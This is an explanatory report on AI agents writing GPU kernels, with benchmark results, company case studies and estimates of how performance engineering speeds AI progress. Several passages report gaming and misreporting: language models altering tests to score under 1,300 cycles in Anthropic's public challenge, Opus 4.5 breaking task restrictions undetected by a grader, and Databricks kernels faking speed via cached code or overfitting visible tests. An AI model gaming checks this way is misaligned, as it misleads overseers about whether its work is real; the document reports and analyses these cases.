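Of the six agents tested, GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted score, at 10.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.9%. Neither matched the kernels Alibaba already used. On the median operation, Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 99% of the speed of the existing ones and GPT-5.5's at 85%. The other four agents' kernels ran at 33% or less.

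The agents look worse on the 10.7% figure than in the comparison with existing kernels. On the median operation, Opus 4.7 nearly matched Alibaba's code while reaching about 10% of the hardware limit, so Alibaba's code is probably far from the limit too.

Opus 4.7's median score was 21% on memory-bound operations but 0.9% on compute-bound ones, which are limited by arithmetic speed and need careful tiling and overlap. GPT-5.5 led overall because it reached 7.4% on the compute-bound operations.

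Some agents avoided the hard part of the task, which was writing kernels in FlyDSL, a language that hardly appears in the models' training data. Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's own model, gave correct results for 85% of the cases, but its programs spent only 44% of their running time in FlyDSL code and the rest in PyTorch or the manufacturer's finished kernels. Someone who needs a fast answer may not mind, but this works only if a good kernel already exists.

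The agents had to use an unfamiliar language on an unnamed accelerator that NVIDIA didn't make, much like an engineer working with new hardware. Their low scores suggest that in spring 2026, agents were weakest where laboratories most need specialists. But they may have lacked information more than ability. Yang and colleagues built an agent with a library, partly contributed by experts, of 298 files of reference kernels and 244 documents on optimisation. In a case study with one of the stronger models, this agent raised the score from 28% to 42% and overtook Alibaba's hand-tuned kernels on both attention operations.

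### The FlashInfer contest

FlashInfer is an open library of kernels for running language models. In 2026, the machine-learning systems conference MLSys hosted a contest to write faster versions of several FlashInfer operations for NVIDIA's B200 GPU using AI. A team at Baidu entered every track and compared two ways of working. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

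In the first method, people directed the agents, which mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the second, a search program ran without human direction. The times below are averages in microseconds.

| Operation | FlashInfer | Agents with expert direction | Autonomous agents | Autonomous time / directed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 124.4 | 6.9 | 32.7 | 4.7 |
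| Sparse attention | 331.7 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 2.0 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 8-bit | 463.9 | 286.3 | 1,742.6 | 6.1 |
| Gated delta network, whole prompt | 712.2 | 52.0 | 688.9 | 13.2 |
| Gated delta network, one token at a time | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 1.35 |

(A gated delta network replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far.)

In all five cases, the directed agents' kernels were faster than the autonomous agents' kernels, by factors of 1.35 to 13. In two cases, the autonomous agents' kernels were slower than the library they were meant to outperform. Baidu made these measurements itself under contest conditions, and they are not official contest scores.

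The experts built the programs that tested and timed each kernel on every size in the contest, and wrote reusable instructions for profiling and for choosing what to try next. They collected good existing kernels for the agents to study. When progress stalled, they switched between GPT and Claude, moved to another programming language or had several agents debate the problem. They also decided which kernels to keep. The agents wrote the code, adapted the reference kernels, read the profiles and suggested experiments.

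The comparison does not separate the effects of expertise and effort. The autonomous search had only 10 to 40 rounds per operation, and it had 10 on the operation where it fell furthest behind the directed kernel. A longer search might have closed part of the gap. The directed kernel for that operation was fast mainly because it used a different method, which processes the text in chunks and uses hardware features new to Blackwell. Ten rounds may have been too few to find that method without a hint.

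Even the directed agents produced a kernel with a fault that the standard check, three trials with random inputs, didn't catch. After the submission, more trials showed that the kernel for choosing tokens sometimes picked the wrong ones when scores were close. A kernel that fails on 1% of inputs will pass three trials 97% of the time. The team hadn't tested every candidate more thoroughly because B200 time is expensive, and it later identified a more cautious version to fall back on.

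GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The contest shows how much direction the earlier models needed, but not how much a current model needs.

### Expert designs and GPT-6 Astra

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, better isolates the value of expert ideas. Five models worked on 26 tasks on the B200, including attention, mixture-of-experts layers and number-format conversions. Each model tried every task twice, with the same tools and up to 350 turns each time. On one of the two attempts, it also received a written explanation of how an expert's kernel works, without the code or the exact settings.

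One task comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters. It transforms a batch of matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, in five steps. The obvious program changes the whole matrix X at every step. In simplified form, step k computes

R = X × Xᵀ, then P = aI + bR + cR², then new X = P × X

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and a, b and c are fixed numbers for that step. R and P have only 4,096 columns. The expert's program therefore multiplies the small matrices P from several steps together first and applies the product to X once. It can also update R directly, as P × R × Pᵀ, without going back to X.

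Rounding errors build up, so the program applies the product after two steps, recomputes R from the new X and then does the other three steps. By a rough count, this saves about a fifth of the arithmetic. R is symmetric, so the kernel can save more by computing only half of it. The written guidance explains this algebra, where each matrix should stay in memory and how to schedule the work on the chip.

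The table shows the average speed of each model's kernels as a share of the speed of the experts' kernels, which came from public projects such as FlashAttention and vLLM.

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra was the only model that outperformed the experts' kernels on average without the experts' advice. Those kernels were about 42 times as fast as plain PyTorch in this test, so they are a far more demanding standard than the one in the early benchmarks.

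The guidance raised the speed of Astra's kernels by 24%, Opus 4.8's by 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 53%. The two weakest models gained only 14% and 19%, perhaps because they couldn't carry out the designs. Expert advice seems to help most when a model can implement a good design but wouldn't produce one unaided. Astra gained most from advice on the algebra. The other two models that Li and colleagues studied in detail gained more from advice on the chip's execution than from advice on moving data.

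The 115% may not mean that Astra beats human specialists in general. The experts' code is public, so Astra may have seen some of it in training. A public library also has to work for many users and sizes, while each task here covered only a few sizes, so an expert who tuned for those might win back the lead. People also had to choose the operations, write the reference code and build checks strict enough to stop cheating.

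Still, the result weakens the assumption behind the 1.2% estimate for language-model training. That estimate excluded the 64% of step time spent in well-tuned kernels for attention and matrix multiplication. If agents could make all of those kernels 15% faster, the whole step would run 1.09 times as fast. That is probably too optimistic, because Li and colleagues picked operations that a better algorithm or data flow can speed up, and ordinary matrix multiplication offers few opportunities for this.

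## Are AI systems already doing this work inside companies?

Several companies that employ performance engineers have started giving parts of the job to AI systems. Their reports cover things that benchmarks leave out, such as real job applicants, production code and faults on large clusters. But most of these companies sell AI models or computing services, and they measured nearly everything themselves, so outsiders can't check the figures below.

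### A hiring test on an imaginary chip

The longest record comes from a test that Hume designed to help Anthropic hire performance engineers. Over 1,000 applicants have completed it since early 2024, and Anthropic hired dozens of them, including people who got its Trainium cluster running.

Hume wrote a simulator for a fictional accelerator similar to Google's TPUs. Applicants receive a slow program for this chip and try to make it run in fewer clock cycles. In the original version, the chip had several cores, each of which could apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Each core also had several execution units that could work in the same cycle if the programmer packed their instructions together. Programmers had to move data in and out of a small, fast memory themselves, which an ordinary processor does automatically.

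Packing instructions well can save a lot of time. Suppose each item in a list needs a load, a calculation and a store, and each operation takes one cycle on a different unit. Doing these one after another takes 300 cycles for 100 items. If the chip loads the third item while it calculates the second and stores the first, and so on down the list, it needs only 102 cycles.

The program in the test moves many items through a tree, and each item's path depends on the data. This is awkward for a chip that applies the same instruction to many numbers, because neighbouring items may take different paths. The original program did everything in sequence and contained a bug that applicants had to find first. Anthropic normally forbids AI in such tests but allowed it in this one because its engineers use AI at work. Many applicants enjoyed the problem enough to continue past the four-hour limit, and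 some of the best wrote small optimising compilers for the chip.

### How Claude overtook the applicants

According to Hume, by May 2025 more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every result people had achieved in four hours.

Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the hiring test there. He added features to the chip and removed the extra cores, since Claude had already solved that part. He also shortened the test from four hours to two, because scheduling the longer test had delayed hiring by weeks.

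The second version worked for several months, until an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. The model then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that memory bandwidth ruled out further gains. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best score any applicant had achieved in that time. The hint probably helped a good deal, because it revealed that a better solution existed. However, the applicant who set that score had relied heavily on Claude 4.

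The starting program for the two-hour version takes 18,532 cycles. Hume published these results:

| Model | Conditions | Cycles | Speedup over the starting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours, with Anthropic's test software | 2,164 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An ordinary session in Claude Code | 1,790 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours, with the test software | 1,579 | 11.7 |
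| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours | 1,548 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, with the test software | 1,487 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, with improved test software | 1,363 | 13.6 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. The test software lets a model use much more computation than an ordinary session does. Extending the run from two hours to 11.5 hours reduced the cycle count by only 6%, and improving the software around the model reduced it by a further 8%.

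Anthropic's pages differ slightly on whether Opus 4.5 matched or beat the best applicant. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, says the model scored higher than any applicant ever had within two hours. A footnote explains that this score came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. So the model matched the best two-hour score in one ordinary session and beat it with parallel attempts. If the announcement refers to the 1,579-cycle run, the margin was about 12%.

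The same footnote adds that, without a time limit, the model matched "the best-ever human candidate". This seems to conflict with Hume's account, in which the fastest human solution, also written without a time limit, was still much faster than anything Claude had achieved. The footnote may be comparing the model's score without a time limit with the best human score from the two-hour test. Hume's account is later and more detailed, so it is the better source, but Anthropic has not disclosed how many cycles the fastest human solution takes. Several stronger models have appeared since, so people may no longer be ahead.

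Anthropic released the original test as a public challenge. All submissions below 1,300 cycles on the first day were invalid, because language models had altered the tests to make the problem easier.

### Two attempts at a harder test

Hume didn't want to ban AI from the test, because people still do important work at Anthropic with AI at hand. He first tried a problem from his own job, rearranging a table of data in a TPU's registers without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by rearranging the whole computation. When Hume blocked that route and gave the model longer to think, it solved the original problem too. He suspects its training data included many similar solutions, since engineers on many kinds of chip have faced this problem.

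Hume based his next test on a series of programming games. Its puzzles use a tiny, unusual set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried it on, while colleagues who knew the problem less well than Hume could still outperform the model. Applicants get no debugging tools, so they have to decide which ones are worth building. Early scores agree well with the quality of applicants' past work, but Hume regrets that the test no longer resembles the job.

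His experience fits the independent tests, in which agents also did poorly in a kernel language that they had hardly seen in training.

### A training program that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

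Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes what seems to be the same task, since it uses the same human baseline. The code trains a small language model using only a CPU, and Opus 4.5 made it run 16.5 times as fast.

If this is the same task, it leaves out most of what makes large training runs hard, such as dividing the model among chips, hiding the time spent on communication and recovering from failed machines. The starting code must also have been very inefficient. In the 2012 Intel study of the Ninja gap, expert code on an ordinary processor was up to 53 times as fast as simple code, so a factor of 52 is about what an excellent programmer might gain from a naive program. A large run that already has a model FLOP utilisation of 40% could become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, unless engineers reduced the arithmetic or changed the number format.

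Anthropic warns against reading the factor of 52 as a speedup of real training, because the factor depends on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers comparisons between models, and with a person, more informative. The comparison with a person is limited, though, because four to eight hours is a short time for this kind of work, and Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a week.

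The system card also reports a kernel task, on which Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour of human work and a 200-fold speedup with eight hours. Opus 4.5's best attempt achieved a 252-fold speedup. Anthropic had dropped two other variants of the task, which restricted the changes a model could make. Anthropic's software repeatedly prompted the model to look for further gains, which often led it to break the restrictions in ways the grader did not detect.

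### Google's 23% and 1%

Speedups on production code are smaller but more relevant. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select the best ones. It found a better way to divide the matrices in a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

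Amdahl's law explains the difference. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If this saved 1% of the whole training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of that time. But 1% is still worth millions of dollars a year on a large cluster. The change was also fairly safe, because AlphaEvolve altered how the kernel split up the multiplication without changing the mathematics.

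### Meta's many small kernels

Meta has probably published the most about using AI-generated kernels in production. An engineer gives its system the name of an operation, a type of chip and a speed target. A language model writes candidate kernels, which the system compiles, checks, times and profiles. A search program decides which candidates to develop further, combine or abandon, and may go through hundreds of them. *KernelEvolve* (2025) lists Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own models among those that write the code.

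No public model has learned to program Meta's MTIA chips, because their documentation is private. The system therefore looks up the relevant parts of the manuals as it works. For example, if the profile shows that a kernel is limited by memory bandwidth, it retrieves the pages on the chip's memory. Engineers have to write and organise these documents, but that is much less work than writing every kernel.

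Meta needs so many kernels because its advertising models use over 200 operations just to prepare their input data. According to the *KernelEvolve* paper, an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one operation for one kind of chip. Optimising 200 operations for three kinds of chip would therefore take one expert 25 to 100 years, and new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months. Even a simple missing kernel can slow requests down. In one comparison, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds when Meta prepared the data on separate servers, and within 61 milliseconds when it prepared the data before the request reached its chips.

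Without KernelEvolve, Meta would probably have left much of this work undone, because an operation that takes little computing time rarely justifies weeks of a specialist's time.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, gives results for whole models. The generated kernels raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model, by more than 60% on NVIDIA GPUs. This gain is especially impressive because Andromeda already used PyTorch's compiler and NVIDIA's libraries. The kernels also raised the training throughput of another advertising model by more than 25% on Meta's MTIA chips.

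A 60% gain in throughput is plausible for this kind of model, though. Agarwal and colleagues found that a recommendation model spent 58% of its inference time in kernels with room for improvement. If the same were true of Andromeda, those kernels would have to become about 2.8 times as fast to produce that gain. Several kernels in Meta's paper sped up by more than that.

The gains on single kernels vary a lot with the chip and the size of the data. The table shows some results from the *KernelEvolve* paper. The baseline for the convolution is the faster of two PyTorch versions. The lookup replaces ID numbers with their positions in a list.

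| Operation | Chip | Size | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16-bit | H100 | The main production size | 1.62 |
| Convolution, 16-bit | H100 | A much wider layer, outside the tuning target | 0.49 |
| ID lookup | MTIA v2i | Batch of 2,000 | 0.78 |
| ID lookup | MTIA v2i | Batch of 50,000 | 4.07 |
| ID lookup | MTIA v3 | Batch of 8,000 | 1.36 |
| ID lookup | MTIA v3 | Batch of 50,000 | 0.80 |

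The batch size with the largest speedup on the older MTIA chip produced a slowdown on the newer one. Part of the fourfold speedup came from PyTorch lacking the software to run some steps on the chip, so it had to run them on an ordinary processor. For the lookup, Meta's software checks the data size and uses PyTorch's version when the generated kernel would be slower.

Meta's descriptions of its checks don't quite agree. In the blog post, Meta claims that generated kernels have to match the reference bit for bit, but in the paper it describes comparisons within small tolerances. Meta also reports that every kernel for the 250 *KernelBench* tasks was correct and faster than PyTorch's, while in the paper it claims only that they all passed. A perfect score on that benchmark is limited evidence because its original checks let some faulty kernels through. Daily use on production models is a better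 test, but Meta hasn't published how often generated kernels fail there.

Building the system took a lot of human expertise. The blog post thanks 92 people, including Tri Dao, who worked on all four FlashAttention papers. Some may have helped only briefly, but a company without such engineers would find it hard to copy the system.

### Checking becomes the slow part

Databricks, which sells data and AI services, described its own system, Proteus, in September 2026. Proteus writes kernels for the exact sizes a model uses rather than for general use. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin report that Proteus's kernels for parts of the language model Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM on NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

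Their one detailed example is an operation that updates a gated delta network (the alternative to attention from the FlashInfer contest) one token at a time. The first correct candidate was slower than the existing kernel, which took 25 microseconds. Proteus then split the search by size, and its fastest kernel took 18 microseconds. The best speedup for any size was 1.6, below the range the article reports for the model's kernels as a group. Later attempts in C++ failed to build and used up the remaining budget. The article gives no speedup for the whole model and doesn't claim that customers' requests run on these kernels.

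Li and colleagues at Databricks found that some candidate kernels had misleading test results. One looked fast because it reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another launched its GPU commands all at once, while the program launched the old kernel's commands separately. A third did well only on the sizes in the visible tests. The team now clears leftover code, keeps some tests hidden, times the winners again and cross-checks with several timers when needed. They also flag speedups that exceed the chip's physical limits.

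Proteus can draft many kernels in parallel, but each draft needs repeated tests on a real GPU that is running nothing else, so testing is now slower than writing. A company therefore still needs people who can tell whether a kernel is really fast or the measurement is wrong, although they can reuse one good set of checks for thousands of kernels.

Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers, also validates AI-generated kernels in its serving software. Its *Agentic kernels in production* reports that these kernels cut response time by 42.3% for the image model Qwen-Image and by 15.2% for FLUX.2, another image model. They raised the output of the language model MiniMax M3 by only 5.5%. These are marketing figures, but a smaller gain for the language model is what one would expect if engineers had already tuned language models more thoroughly than image models.

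### Debugging and deciding what to build

An AI system that works on kernels gets a speed score within seconds or minutes. Performance engineers also look for faults in large clusters, design new systems and decide which problems deserve attention, and none of these tasks has such a clear score. The best example of debugging comes from Anthropic, where a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

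This example is much closer to large-cluster work than any kernel benchmark, but the fault was relatively easy to investigate because so many jobs were crashing that Claude could see whether a change mattered. The summation fault in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run occurred far too rarely for that. Anthropic also chose the example to show what Claude can do, and a company is less likely to publish a long search that failed.

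Broader figures suggest that such successes are becoming common. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded, so the 76% figure is less certain than the increase.

The ability to judge what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments at which researchers had gone down a wrong path, for example while finding out why a training run kept crashing, and asked several models for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better in 64% of cases. But in a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An engineer can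 evidently use Claude as a second opinion, but always following its suggestions would often mean giving up a better choice.

Anthropic also says that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. In a November 2025 survey for the Opus 4.5 *System Card*, none of 18 staff members, most of them heavy users of Claude Code, thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. They found it excellent at well-specified tasks but weak at understanding the overall aim. Their views may have changed since the release of later models.

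According to Hume, the performance engineers now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis, checking that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and human review had become a new bottleneck. AI may take over part of that review too. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

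### Has hiring fallen?

There is little sign so far that companies are hiring fewer performance engineers, which they should be doing if AI systems could replace them. Anthropic's advert for GPU performance engineers was still open in August 2026, more than a year after Opus 4 beat most applicants on the hiring test, and the Databricks article ends with an appeal for applicants.

Adverts are weak evidence of hiring, though. Anthropic might now want ten more performance engineers when it would have wanted 50 without Claude. Demand could also stay high for a while even if AI does most of the coding. When a kernel takes hours to write instead of weeks, a company will want many more kernels, as Meta's case suggests, and somebody has to build and maintain the checks.

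Junior engineers may be affected first. Claude is now best at the short, well-defined optimisation tasks on which Anthropic's new graduates could prove themselves. If laboratories stop giving such tasks to junior staff, they will need another way to train the people who later debug their largest runs.

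## How much faster would AI progress be with more of these engineers?

In December 2018, programmers and AI researchers debated a similar question online. One writer argued that the effort of engineers and researchers probably contributed more to AI progress than growing computing power did. Much of the evidence came from DAWNBench, Stanford's contest for training a model to a fixed accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible.

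### Ten days to 18 minutes

One DAWNBench task was to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first entry took 10 days on eight of NVIDIA's K80 GPUs and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, a team from fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, did it in 18 minutes for $35, and a slower entry by the same team cost only $14. (The team paid a discounted rate for spare cloud capacity, whereas the first entry's cost was at full price, so the comparison exaggerates the saving.)

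Hardware explains part of the gain, because the 18-minute entry used 128 V100 GPUs. But training time on a single machine with eight V100s also fell, from 15 hours to 3 in four months. Most of the techniques were already known but missing from the standard libraries, so someone only had to implement them. The writer reasoned that researchers desperate for computing power would have done this long before.

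A commenter objected that the 15-hour run had used 32-bit numbers. Switching to 16 bits lets the V100 use its Tensor Cores, which the commenter thought should alone give more than a fivefold speedup. The writer agreed that this made the result less impressive, but said that getting 16-bit training to work also takes engineering effort. Google's TPU entries had used 16 bits from the start, and their time on a single Cloud TPU still fell from 12 hours 30 minutes to 2 hours 44 minutes.

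The commenter suspected that the first half of that gain came from cleaning up code written for older hardware. The last doubling came after Google adopted two of fast.ai's ideas, training on small images before larger ones and using a better learning-rate schedule. Both change how the model learns, so an engineer who knew only the chip would not have found them.

Another participant said that if training time did limit progress and engineers could reduce it a lot, hiring more of them would speed up AI directly. It would also widen the gaps between organisations, because a rich newcomer could no longer catch up by reading papers and buying chips. The participant also worried that heavily tuned systems would be hard to change, as in chip manufacturing, where a new material that helps one group of engineers can disrupt the work of all the others.

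Later evidence counts against the writer's doubts about computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and reports that models' capabilities have risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of that computation. But software has improved greatly too. According to the paper, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

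The prediction about gaps between organisations was partly right. DeepSeek needed unusually deep engineering expertise to get so much out of 2,048 chips with slow links, and a newcomer could not have bought that expertise with money alone. But anyone can now install FlashAttention or Megatron-LM for free, so a newcomer starts much further along than the 2018 argument implied.

### Turning utilisation into months

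Effective compute makes it possible to compare an engineer's gain with the gain from buying more chips. For a single training run, it is the product of five quantities:

effective compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × time × MFU × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation the laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. Halving the computation needed doubles the effective compute. (Not everyone uses the term this way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it means the amount of research that AI systems can do on a given stock of chips.)

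Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate. Because growth multiplies, the time that a one-off gain is worth depends on logarithms:

months gained = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(5)

Raising MFU from 40% to 60% is a 1.5-fold gain, worth 12 × ln(1.5)/ln(5) = 3.0 months. Even 100% MFU would be only a 2.5-fold gain, worth 6.8 months. Single kernels on an H100 rarely exceed 80–85% of the rated speed, so a whole run could hardly do better than 80%, which would be worth 5.2 months.

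These are the months a laboratory would otherwise wait for a larger run. The gain is smaller when measured against overall progress, because algorithms improve at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, and a gain of a given size saves less time.

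| Change | Factor | Months of growth in training computation (5× a year) | Months of growth in effective compute (15× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time | 1.01 | 0.07 (about two days) | 0.04 |
| ByteDance's gain over Megatron-LM | 1.34 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| MFU from 40% to 60% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| MFU from 40% to 80% | 2 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| MFU from 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

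A similar conversion for capabilities uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of e (2.72). Raising MFU from 40% to 60% would then add 6.5 × ln(60/40), or about 2.6 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

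A laboratory that raises its MFU to 60% and keeps it there stays three months ahead of where it would have been, but its training computation doesn't grow any faster afterwards. If the improvement takes two years, the laboratory gets 27 months' growth in 24 months, which is about 13% faster. To repeat this in the next two years, its engineers would have to raise MFU to 90%.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about kernels. If kernels run at 50% of the possible speed, engineers can make them at most twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about a tenth of the 700-fold improvement since GPT-2.

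The gain saves more time if hardware growth slows. If power or money limited growth in training computation to a doubling each year, going from 40% to 60% would save seven months, and reaching 100% would save almost 16. A shortage of performance engineers would then delay a laboratory more than it does today.

### What the seven-month ceiling leaves out

MFU measures only how well a run uses the chips' rated speed, and performance engineers can also change other terms in the formula. Low-precision formats raise the rated speed itself. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the multiplication speed on an H800, and doubling training speed would be worth 5.2 months. On Rubin, the rated 8-bit speed is 4.4 times the 16-bit speed, and a gain that large in training speed would be worth 11 months. Real gains are smaller because only the multiplications speed up, and the chip's designers deserve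 much of the credit. But DeepSeek's work on scaling factors and running totals shows that a laboratory can't get the gain without engineers who can keep the model accurate.

Engineers can also make it practical to use model designs that need less computation. DeepSeek's engineers did this by overlapping the communication between sub-networks with computation. If DeepSeek-V3 were exactly as good as the largest Llama 3 model, its nearly tenfold reduction in arithmetic per token would equal about 17 months of progress, though only part of that would be due to the engineers.

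Experiments may benefit more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024. The rest went to experiments and to training that didn't end up in a released model. Tuning only the final run therefore affects a tenth of that computation, while a faster shared kernel helps with nearly all of it. Research code also changes constantly, so it probably runs at a lower MFU than a carefully prepared final run and has more room for improvement.

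Serving models with fewer chips frees chips for research. In an invented example, a laboratory uses half its chips for customers and half for research. If engineers serve the same customers with a fifth fewer chips, research's share grows from 50% to 60% of the total, a 1.2-fold gain worth 1.4 months. The laboratory could instead keep those chips serving customers and spend the extra revenue on new hardware.

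The calculation also starts from an MFU of 40%, which laboratories reach only because they already employ specialists. Without them, MFU might fall to 20%, putting a laboratory 5.2 months behind, or to 10%, putting it 10.3 months behind. A fall to 20% is plausible, since better software roughly doubled the speed of one model on AMD's MI300X. The loss would also recur, because each new chip makes some of the old tuning useless. A laboratory that stopped replacing its specialists might notice little at first and then fall behind when it changed hardware.

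The existing team is probably worth more than the same number of additional engineers, because the first specialists fix the large faults that halve the speed of a run and leave smaller ones for later hires.

### What another engineer adds to research

Economists model a laboratory as producing research from labour and computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for scarce chips with more or better researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each extra researcher adds less because researchers have to wait for experiments. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

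A simpler rule is enough for a small change in staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money as efficiently as possible, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. Suppose a laboratory has 150 performance engineers who cost $1 million each and a research budget of $10 billion (the cost and the budget are invented). The engineers then make up 1.5% of spending, and doubling their number would raise research effort by only about 1%.

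This rule assumes that the laboratory can hire as many engineers as it wants. If it can't, each extra engineer is worth more than they cost, and the share of spending understates the gain. Performance engineers may well be scarce in this way, since even a 0.1% gain on a large cluster is worth more than the highest advertised salary. If doubling the team added ten times as much as its share of spending implies, research effort would rise by about 11%. That would be a large gain for a laboratory, but it would not transform the pace of AI progress.

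Performance engineers count as labour, but their work produces extra computing power. If laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, another performance engineer should therefore be worth more than another researcher with ideas to test, at least until utilisation gets close to its limit.

### Two estimates that point opposite ways

To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so if the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have used far more computing power per employee as a result.

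The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power, is 2.58. This means that when staff become twice as expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory uses about six times as much computing power per employee. On this estimate, extra researchers could make up for a lack of chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models.

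The second estimate allows for growth in the size of models. Researchers often need to test an idea at close to the scale of the best current models, and each test takes more computation as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which they calculated from the ratio of research computation to training computation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers look like almost perfect complements.

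The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers and engineers from sales or operations staff, so they couldn't measure the effect of performance engineers in particular. They also had no direct figures for research computation, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

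That assumption seriously weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. In Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI, 90% of research and development computation was outside final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio, although the categories may not match exactly.

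The first estimate also depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they changed the method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and computing power mild complements rather than substitutes. They still describe their results as qualitatively similar in all the checks. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

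The second version also changes what a performance engineer is worth. If a faster kernel speeds up experiments and the final run equally, and the laboratory uses the gain to train a larger model, the ratio between them stays the same, so the laboratory gets a better model but no more near-frontier experiments. To run more of them, it has to keep the final run at its old size and use the saved compute for research.

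### How much the bottleneck dispute matters for hiring

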